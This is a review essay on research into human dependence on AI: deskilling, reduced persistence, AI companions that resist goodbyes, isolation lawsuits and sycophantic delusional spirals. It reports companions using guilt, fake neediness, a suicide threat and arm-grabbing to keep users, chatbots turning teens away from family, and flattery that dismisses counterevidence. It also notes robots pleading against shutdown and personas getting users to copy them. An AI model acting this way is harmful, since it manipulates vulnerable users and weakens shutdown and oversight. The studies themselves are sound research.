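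*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, an author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

### Giving up sooner

The tests described so far mostly measure what people can do when they try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also measured whether people tried. In the first of three experiments, US adults, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, worked through 12 fraction problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

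The second experiment repeated this with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension. The table gives the results for the last three problems. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two figures.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct (AI group / control) | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 23% / 15% |
| Fractions, better controls | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 19% / 16% |
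| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 16% / 10% |

In each experiment, the people who had used AI made more mistakes and skipped more problems. The skipped problems account for about half of the gap in correct answers. Some of these people would have got those problems wrong anyway, so lost persistence may explain less than half of the gap. The difference in skipping was also not statistically significant in the second experiment, which was the largest.

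The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. The control group therefore lost 26% of its members and the AI group only 3%, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the practice began, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

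Among the AI users in the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, while those who had asked for hints got 76% right. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that direct answers cause most of the harm, though they note that the link may not be causal. The results for the 37 people who reported not using the AI at all support this caution. They got 89% right, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had AI help. People who chose not to use the AI probably differed from the rest in ways that three easy screening problems didn't detect, such as how hard they were willing to work.

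Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. An AI that finishes a problem in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slower and harder. People who rarely work alone also don't find out what they are capable of. Irritation could be another cause, since the participants had just lost a useful tool and had nothing to gain by continuing. The researchers tested participants immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with the AI, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. But they cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed a lasting loss in performance.

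### A working day without AI

In a survey, de Souza Santos and colleagues asked 119 software practitioners to imagine arriving at work and finding they had no access to language models. In their written answers, 45 said they would work more slowly or with more effort, and 35 said it would make little or no difference. One of the 35 would go back to Google and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Few respondents mentioned any emotional reaction.

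Another 19 said language models were their preferred source of help, and some of them would put off work until the service returned. "I would wait until the LLM was available again," one wrote, after saying that an outage wouldn't affect them much. De Souza Santos and colleagues call this overreliance because the model has replaced colleagues and documentation. It is also the third kind of functional dependence, in which people may still be able to do the work but don't start it.

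The researchers conclude from these answers that functional dependence was common and loss of control rare. But on most of the ten multiple-choice questions about addiction-related behaviour, more than half of the participants answered "often" or "very often". These included questions about feeling restless without a language model and about planning to rely on one less but failing.

The researchers give more weight to the written answers than to the multiple-choice ones, and the written answers seldom described compulsive use or serious disruption. But the written question asked how one day without AI would affect a person's tasks, so someone who had repeatedly failed to cut down had little reason to mention it. The answers were also predictions, and an employer would have to try a day without AI to find out what would happen. Nobody had checked statistically that the multiple-choice questions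 measure addiction. The researchers also chose participants for their range of experience and don't offer the results as estimates of how common any of this is among programmers.

### When is a lower score a harm?

A driver who has used satellite navigation for ten years might take longer to cross a city with a paper map than someone who has only ever used paper maps. She would do badly in a removal study, but it isn't obvious that anything is wrong. Her phone nearly always works, she can ask for directions when it doesn't, and she may be glad to think about something else on the way. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) makes a similar point about tools such as writing, which have often led people to reorganise mental work rather than get worse at it.

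A low score also doesn't show a loss if the person could never do the work without AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft software developers, and 36.9% described work they couldn't do before AI.

Losing a skill becomes harmful if the tool may be unavailable when it's needed. An ambulance driver who can't find a street without satellite navigation puts patients at risk whenever the signal fails. During an outage, the programmer who would go back to Google has a slow day. How much the loss matters therefore depends on how often the AI fails, what happens when it does, and what people can use instead.

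A person may also need the skill to supervise the AI. A lorry driver, for example, has to notice when the suggested route leads to a bridge that is too low. DevClass (2026) quotes AI safety researchers in Shen and Tamkin's programme, who are concerned that supervising more capable AI becomes harder "if humans have weaker capabilities". In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the groups differed most on questions about debugging, the skill programmers need to find mistakes in AI-written code. Colonoscopy software can miss polyps, so the doctor's own ability to spot them remains a safeguard. As AI improves and makes fewer mistakes, people get less practice at catching them.

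Finally, the person may not have agreed to lose the skill. The driver bought her satellite navigation and could have guessed what it would do to her map-reading. A doctor whose hospital installs new software has less choice, and may not notice any decline. In the Polish study, any harm fell on patients examined without AI, who had no say in their doctors' earlier use of it. Children are poorly placed to agree because they can't yet judge what a skill is for. As Liu and colleagues point out, a calculator can do fractions, but a student who never understands them will struggle with algebra.

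### AI agents

None of these removal studies tested an AI agent working through a long task on its own. An agent can plan and carry out a whole job, so its user may practise even less than someone who copies answers from a chatbot. In the programming trial and the fractions experiments, people who handed over the whole task had the lowest scores afterwards. If handing it over caused those low scores, agents could make the problem worse.

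The existing evidence on agents consists mainly of reported failures. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two public databases and found 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. They classed 54 of these (7.8%) as unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency. Their definition of an agent includes companion apps. In 49 of the 54 cases, the system had low autonomy, meaning the user was involved at each step, and most involved people who confided in a chatbot or consulted it. In the other five, the system took the lead.

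One incident could belong to several categories, and the databases contain only failures that became public, so the 54 cases don't show how common dependency is. The databases are especially likely to miss functional dependence, because a programmer slowly getting worse at debugging doesn't make the news the way a suicide or a car crash does.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues' main example of cognitive dependency is a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. The driver had used it regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip it was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the highway.

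Nothing in this account suggests that he had forgotten how to drive. If someone had switched Autopilot off and tested him, he might have driven well. His mistake was overreliance, which had become a habit after months of trouble-free use.

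## Why do some people find it hard to leave an AI companion?

Some companion apps send pleading messages when users say goodbye, and some AI characters claim to need the user or to understand them better than anyone else. Users may also stay because they are lonely or because they can't take their history with the companion to another service. Experiments show that these pleas can keep people in the chat for another minute or two. The evidence that any of this keeps people for months comes mostly from interviews and online posts, which make it hard to separate the product's effect from the needs of the people who chose it.

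### Saying goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the app a chance to respond before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye (37.4%) used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. Because the users were simulated,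 37.4% is not the share of real users' goodbyes that meet with pressure.

To test whether the pressure works, the researchers asked 1,161 US adults to talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five appeals taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of the 374 manipulative replies | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed |
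|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claim that leaving would hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint, such as "grabbing" the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

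Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which worked by making people curious. People didn't enjoy the conversation more, which is similar to the gap between liking and wanting in Kirk's trials. Some of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they were leaving, and 43% had replied politely.

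In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Its effect doesn't seem to depend on an emotional bond, so it can't explain why someone attached to a companion would find leaving especially hard. Guilt might explain this, but it had no measurable effect on people who had met the companion 15 minutes earlier. Nobody in these experiments was leaving a companion they had known for months.

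Pushy appeals may drive users away. Another 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 74 for restraint and 70 for the claim of hurt, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. It was 43 for the hint, so the appeal that held people longest didn't raise their stated likelihood of quitting. The experiments covered only single sessions, so they can't show whether any of the appeals makes people keep an app for longer.

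Companies may not have written these lines deliberately. Character.AI hosts millions of characters created by users, including one named "possessive boyfriend", and a language model can also pick up the behaviour of a jealous partner from the fiction and online discussions in its training data. However, Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such lines.

### Claims of need and special understanding

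*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 people whose romances with an AI had begun or developed when they were 18 to 25. The researchers recruited them through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships. Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats. Some relationships were with general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude. Six of the 16 relationships had ended. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and some were unusually public about their relationships, so the study shows what can happen but not how often.

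Several companions presented themselves as needing care. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, but he kept asking whether she meant it. Another woman tried to break up with a character who had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. She left, but the threat frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

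People usually stay to comfort an upset friend, and they may feel the same urge even when they know a program generated the distress. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, quotes a user whose companion often begged her not to abandon it. Sometimes she pressed the button for a different reply, then felt bad for erasing what it had said. The paper uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, in ways that serve the product rather than the user. It draws on interviews with people in AI romances, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and the researchers' own conversations with Character.AI characters.

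Other companions claimed a special understanding of the user. When one woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand her. Hiniker and colleagues found a chatbot that encouraged a user to cut off contact with someone and suggested wording for the message. Such replies make leaving harder because they make the companion seem irreplaceable and can weaken the friendships the user would otherwise fall back on. Chen's experiments on relational positioning showed that a model that has taken such a stance tends to keep it for the rest of the conversation.

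Not every companion competes with other people in this way. One encouraged a user who wanted to go out and meet people, although it added that she would always have it until then. Some participants also valued feeling understood. One man's companion claimed to be autistic, like him, and to have had similar trouble with family. He said this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

### Teenagers' accounts

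Teenagers describe similar feelings of obligation. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts by 3,523 people. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 forums for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, then used GPT-4o-mini to identify those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts the model labelled as teenage had the same reference label, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's age, and they reworded the quotations in their paper to protect the people who wrote them.

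One user reported feeling guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Another had a panic attack on waking up to find the site down. A third kept choosing to use the chatbot instead of revising as exams approached. The panic attack and the neglected revision are closer to dependence than most of the attachment seen in the month-long trials.

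Teenagers on the same forums also describe benefits. Some practised difficult conversations with a chatbot, and one gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Others turned to a chatbot when their parents were busy and professional help would have meant waiting for an appointment. Because the researchers searched for signs of attachment and distress, the number of posts on each theme can't show how common the problems or benefits are among teenagers.

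### Memory and money

A companion's memory is one of its attractions. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study felt cared for when a companion brought up a small detail they had mentioned days earlier. But a user who switches to another app has to build up that memory again or try to move the companion to the new app.

Moving a companion to another service is difficult because its character comes from the underlying model, the instructions that describe it, and the record of past conversations. Users can often copy the instructions and conversations, but not a model that a company keeps on its own servers, and a different model given the same text will write differently. One person in the teenagers' study thought that a character recreated on another service "would not feel like the same companion". Another used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform because they couldn't bear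 to wait for access to return.

Paying for a companion can make it harder to leave. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists Replika's prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Basic conversation was free, but subscribers could choose the companion's relationship to them, including partner or spouse, so cancelling could change that relationship. One author in the teenagers' study kept renewing a paid plan because losing access "felt unbearable".

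One of Chen and Hiniker's participants reported a more direct link between emotion and payment. Her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back, after which she had to pay. Chen and Hiniker see this as a way for platforms to make money from relationships, but it may be accidental, since any long conversation would reach the same limit. Her account can't show whether the company designed the character to start arguments or only benefited when it did.

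### Four traits that could make leaving harder

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They analyse four traits in detail and hypothesise paths from the causes of each trait to the harms it might do, which they leave for others to test. They count an effect as a harm only if the person is worse off than they would have been with no companion or with a better-designed one.

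A relationship with an AI companion has no natural endpoint. Human friends move away, change or die, but software doesn't age, so the user has to decide to end the relationship. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it.

A company can also close a companion service or change it so much that the companion seems to have gone. This can happen with simpler products too. In Japan, owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO held mourning ceremonies after repair services ended.

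A companion with high attachment anxiety acts needy or jealous, especially when the user spends time with others. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he was unhappily married because he was really in love with it.

Finally, a companion can make users protective by appearing vulnerable or afraid. In one experiment, people were more likely to leave a small robot on if it objected fearfully to being switched off, and many who left it on cited compassion as a reason.

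| Trait | Hypothesised causes | Hypothesised harms | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No natural endpoint | Software doesn't age, and companies profit from keeping users | Guilt about leaving, less time for other people | Let the relationship wind down or reach an ending |
| Exposure to shutdown | Business decisions, reliance on company servers | Grief, money and effort spent trying to save the companion | Plan for closure, for example by releasing the code |
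| High attachment anxiety | Training for engagement, jealous characters in training data, users' own choice of character | Giving up social activities, exhaustion from reassuring the AI | Encourage time with friends |
| Making users protective | Realistic displays of fear or suffering | Distress, life decisions made for the AI's sake | Explain that the AI isn't distressed when offline |

Some of these remedies conflict with what users want. A companion that gradually ended the relationship might upset the people most attached to it, and Knox and colleagues expect some users to object strongly to a built-in ending. They suggest making the ending happy, as with some Tamagotchi virtual pets, which grew up, found a partner and left.

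A user's protectiveness could also affect other people. Knox and colleagues' "empathic shutdown problem" is whether people who empathise with an AI would agree to shut it down even if they believed it was dangerous. Attached users already copy their companions to other services to save them, and some chatbot personas have got users to spread them.

### When a company changes the companion

A company creates a natural experiment when it abruptly changes or withdraws a companion. Users didn't choose when to lose the companion, so a sudden change in their mood around that time is unlikely to have caused the loss.

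On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users now bluntly told them to change the subject. Some users described this as rejection or heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

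In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. According to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, many users preferred the new model, but others found it mechanical and mourned the old one. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technology. In a post quoted by the Guardian, he called the sudden removal a mistake because users depended on the old models in their workflows. Relying on a model for work is functional dependence, but some protesters were also grieving for a companion.

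De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the two events in a study that Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also increased. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

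The timing is good evidence that the updates caused the change in mood on the forums, but the figures measure posts rather than users. An angry user may post ten times while a contented one posts nothing. The mental health terms in the figures are not diagnoses, and some complaints may have come from customers who were not attached to a companion but had lost a feature they had paid for.

Neither event tested dependence alone. Replika users could still talk to their companions, so their distress may have come from feeling rejected as well as from loss. ChatGPT users could still get help with their work and talk about their problems, but the replies came in a different style. The posts also can't show whether people slept, worked or coped worse afterwards.

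The #Keep4o campaign to restore GPT-4o also combined attachment with a dispute over control. In a small study of the protest, described in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, posts that complained of having no choice were more likely to demand rights or fair treatment, but not more likely to express grief. Roughly 13% to 17% of posts expressed grief or attachment, regardless of how strongly they presented the switch as forced. Some users felt unable to move to a competitor because they didn't think the companion would be the same without GPT-4o.

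### What the user brings

The clearest evidence about products comes from studies that control for differences between users. In the farewell test, the same simulated user received emotional pressure in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies and none of Flourish's, so the difference can't have come from lonelier people choosing PolyBuzz. The experiments with real people rule out the same explanation by randomly assigning the farewell message. Studies of people in established relationships don't control for these differences.

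In the Replika paper, De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users and found that they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. But the researchers recruited these users from Reddit forums about Replika, where the most devoted users are likely to gather. Earlier research cited in the paper describes typical users as people who want more company, have few friends offline or are going through a hard time. For such a person, leaving a companion may mean having nobody to talk to in the evening, even if the app never shows messages urging them to stay.

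Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, and had eight of them keep a diary for four weeks. The researchers recruited participants through flyers, TikTok and community networks. Most had started with practical tasks and moved gradually to personal problems. Some couldn't afford therapy or had lost their therapist when they moved. Others had friends but didn't want to burden them. One remote worker used Claude as a "pseudo friend".

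These participants knew about many of the risks and kept using the chatbots because the alternatives were worse or cost more. Even so, the chatbots' design made it harder to stop. One participant told a chatbot to end the conversation and ask no more questions, but it sent another message promising not to bother them. A man who had built a romantic persona in ChatGPT, and sometimes used it for hours, noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back. After a change to GPT-4o, he tried to move the persona to another platform, but it was no longer the same.

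Vecchione and colleagues conclude that dependence is a predictable result when people with unmet needs use products designed to keep them engaged. Their interviews make this plausible, but the study had no comparison group using a chatbot without those features. De Freitas told Boles he suspects that both app design and differences between users, such as having fewer offline friends, contribute. A company could test this by randomly giving some of its existing users a companion that accepts goodbyes and never claims to need them. If more of those users left, or used it less and felt no worse, the design had probably been keeping them there. If nearly all stayed, their own needs would be the more likely explanation.

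### Alleged isolation from family

Several families have alleged in court that a chatbot came between a teenager and the people who could have helped. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had withdrawn from the people around him as he became attached to one of the company's characters. Knox and colleagues describe the character as repeatedly possessive and note that he died shortly after it asked him to "come home". In a separate lawsuit, families alleged that Character.AI companions had alienated children from their parents. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle the Florida case and several others, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

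The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his closest confidant. They also allege that ChatGPT told him his brother knew only the side of him he had chosen to show, while it had seen everything, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated the company's terms of use.

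*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes later complaints against OpenAI, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

In these cases, courts may have to separate the product's effects from those of problems the user already had. Knox and colleagues note that video game companies and others have defeated similar claims by arguing that a plaintiff's existing tendencies, not the product, caused the harm. But a chatbot can steer a teenager away from help even if the teenager was already in distress before using it. Chat records can show what the chatbot wrote about the teenager's family, but it is much harder to establish whether the teenager would otherwise have confided in them.

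## How can long conversations take over what a person believes?

A chatbot can take over what someone believes by repeatedly agreeing with them, if they count each agreement as fresh evidence and come to rely on the chatbot to judge any objection. A mathematical model shows that even a perfectly rational user can end up certain of something false this way. The evidence from real conversations comes mostly from people who had already come to harm, so it shows how such cases develop but not how much the chatbot caused them.

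### From a hunch to a conviction

Imagine a man who suspects he has found a pattern in prime numbers that nobody else has noticed. He gives the idea a 10% chance of being right and describes it to a chatbot, which calls it promising. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if the idea is right as if it is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence, he should then double the odds each time it agrees. After five agreements, the odds have gone from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9, and his estimate has risen from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%.

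His arithmetic is right, but his assumption may be wrong. If the chatbot agrees with everything, it is just as likely to agree with a bad idea as with a good one. Its agreement therefore carries no information, and his estimate should still be 10%.

Real chatbots fall in between. Suppose this one agrees automatically half the time, and otherwise agrees with 80% of right ideas and 40% of wrong ones. Overall, it agrees with 90% of right ideas and 70% of wrong ones, so each agreement should multiply the odds by about 1.3 instead of 2. Five agreements would justify an estimate of 28%. If it agrees automatically nine times out of ten, five agreements would justify only 12%.

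Even a fairly honest chatbot's agreement wouldn't justify 78% if the man had asked it much the same question five times in one conversation. Its later replies depend on its earlier ones, so five agreements may provide little more evidence than one.

Once the pattern seems established, he asks whether it could break the encryption that banks use, and then whether governments would want to suppress it. If the pattern has a 78% chance of being real, and each later claim has a 78% chance of being true given the one before, the chance that all three are true is only 47%. He won't notice this if he treats each claim as settled before moving on to the next.

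Then a friend who teaches mathematics tells him the pattern isn't real. Suppose she is five times as likely to say this if he is wrong as if he is right. Her objection should lower his estimate from 78% to 42%. But he asks the chatbot, and it agrees with him. He counts this as another agreement, which raises his estimate to 59%. If the chatbot also convinces him that she is jealous and that her opinion should be ignored, his estimate rises to 88%, higher than it was before she objected.

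He used to be able to check the chatbot's opinion against hers, but now he uses the chatbot to decide whether to listen to her. This is epistemic capture even if the pattern turns out to be real.

### Rational users can spiral too

The man misjudged how often chatbots agree with people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better reasoner would be safe, using a simulated user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

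The user wants to know something with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out thinking both equally likely. In each round she states an opinion at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. With probability π it answers sycophantically, making whichever claim best supports the opinion she just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it honestly. She then updates her belief.

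In the basic version, she assumes that the chatbot is always impartial, so each claim multiplies her odds for the answer it supports by 1.5. Hearing twelve more claims for an answer than against it is enough to raise her confidence in it from 50% to over 99%. A small early lean tends to grow, because the more she believes something, the more often she says it and the more often a sycophantic chatbot confirms it. As in Qiu's lock-in model, she mistakes her own opinion, repeated by the chatbot, for independent evidence.

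The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point, which they call a catastrophic spiral. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when every reply was. Replies that are always sycophantic contain no information about the truth, so the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. A chatbot that made random false claims also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors didn't follow their opinions.

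They then tried two remedies, separately and together.

| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot can make false claims** | Spirals increase with sycophancy, up to 50% | Far fewer spirals, but still above the impartial rate when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| **Chatbot reports only true evidence** | Fewer spirals, but they still increase with sycophancy | Few spirals, but above the impartial rate once 20% of replies are sycophantic |

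Restricting the chatbot to true statements doesn't solve the problem because it can still choose which truths to mention. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of pointing to the false answer. If it picks one at random, it will report misleading evidence 40% of the time. If it picks evidence for the false answer whenever it can, that rises to 64%.

The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but has to work out during the conversation how often this one is being sycophantic. She learns to ignore an extremely sycophantic chatbot because its sycophancy is easy to detect, but a moderately sycophantic one is harder to detect and still seems worth listening to. Selectively presented facts are also harder to spot than fabrications, so a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things misled informed users more often than one that made things up.

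Two well-known cases suggest that suspecting a chatbot of flattery isn't always enough to protect real users either. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but continued to spiral into delusion. Torres's case is weak evidence about the effect of flattery alone, because ketamine can also distort a person's sense of reality.

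The model leaves out most of what might protect a real user. The simulated user has no friends, books or search engine, and can't get bored and leave. Her question is also fixed, so the model doesn't cover conversations that move on to bolder claims. She starts out giving the false answer a 50% chance, while most people would start much lower on the idea that they live in a false universe. In the model, a lower starting belief in the false answer makes spirals rarer without changing the overall pattern. The researchers also acknowledge that the model omits other common features of these cases, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people.

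Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot no better than an ideal reasoner would. This holds only if the chatbot is their only source of information. Someone who reasons badly but talks to a friend may do better than a perfect reasoner who hears only from the chatbot. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or illness, but it can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen.

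### Nineteen people's chat logs

The most detailed evidence from real delusional spirals comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected chat logs from 19 people, totaling 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of these people responded to a survey about psychological harm from chatbots, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The model was usually GPT-4o in the cases where the researchers could identify it.

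Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and nine involved the belief that an AI was sentient. One user discussed physics with a chatbot, which gave a mistaken explanation. The user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot praised the plan. Another user began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters, whom the chatbot played. A third, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

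One case closely matches the last step of the prime-number example. A user who believed a chatbot was sentient showed it articles and comments from people they knew that contradicted this belief. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were trying to suppress.

To find patterns across the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might write. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, used these codes to label every message.

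| Group | Number of codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | Chatbot praises the user's idea, gives it grand significance or dismisses counterevidence |
| Relationship | 4 | User or chatbot expresses romantic interest or friendship |
| Delusional content | 8 | User endorses a delusion; chatbot claims to be sentient |
| Self-harm and violence | 8 | User expresses suicidal thoughts; chatbot discourages or encourages them |
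| Mental health | 2 | User mentions isolation or a diagnosis |

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy according to the paper's introduction, but the figure is more than 70% in a figure caption and in Moore and colleagues' summary. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of theirs.

More than 45% of all messages showed some sign of delusion, but this category is very broad. It includes any claim that a chatbot is sentient and any mystical talk of AI "awakening". Some philosophers take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously, so a user who raises it isn't necessarily deluded.

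The quality of the labels also varies greatly from code to code. Seven of the researchers checked a sample of 560 messages, with three judging each one. Their overall agreement was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini's overall agreement with the majority was 0.57. The researchers tested each code on only 20 messages.

| Code | Agreement between humans (kappa) | Gemini's labels that most humans accepted |
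|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot encourages violence | 0.88 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | 0.79 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 11 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 0.53 | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot gives something grand significance | 0.17 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | −0.07 | No labels to check |

Gemini applied the "grand significance" code to 37.5% of the chatbots' messages. If only 4 in 13 of those labels are right, the true share is closer to 12%. But 13 messages are too few for a good estimate, and the human raters hardly agreed with one another. The sycophancy total depends partly on this code. The code closest to epistemic capture is "dismissing counterevidence", and the raters agreed on it no better than chance.

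After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, perhaps because people who are already attached to a chatbot talk to it for longer. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through. At that point, 500 messages remain in a conversation of 1,000, but only 10 remain in a conversation of 20. The researchers therefore can't tell from this comparison whether romance keeps people talking.

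The chatbots tended to return users' affection. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. It is unclear how many users expressed romantic interest, because Moore and colleagues report 19 in one place and 15 in another.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages and violent thoughts about others in 82, all confirmed by hand by two of the researchers. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases and encouraged self-harm in 9.9%. The paper again gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence in the violent cases, 33.3% and 17%. Both depend on Gemini's labels, and the human reviewers rejected the label for seven of the ten messages Gemini had marked as encouraging violence. Gemini may be more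 accurate on replies to violent messages, but the often-repeated 33.3% figure is weakly supported.

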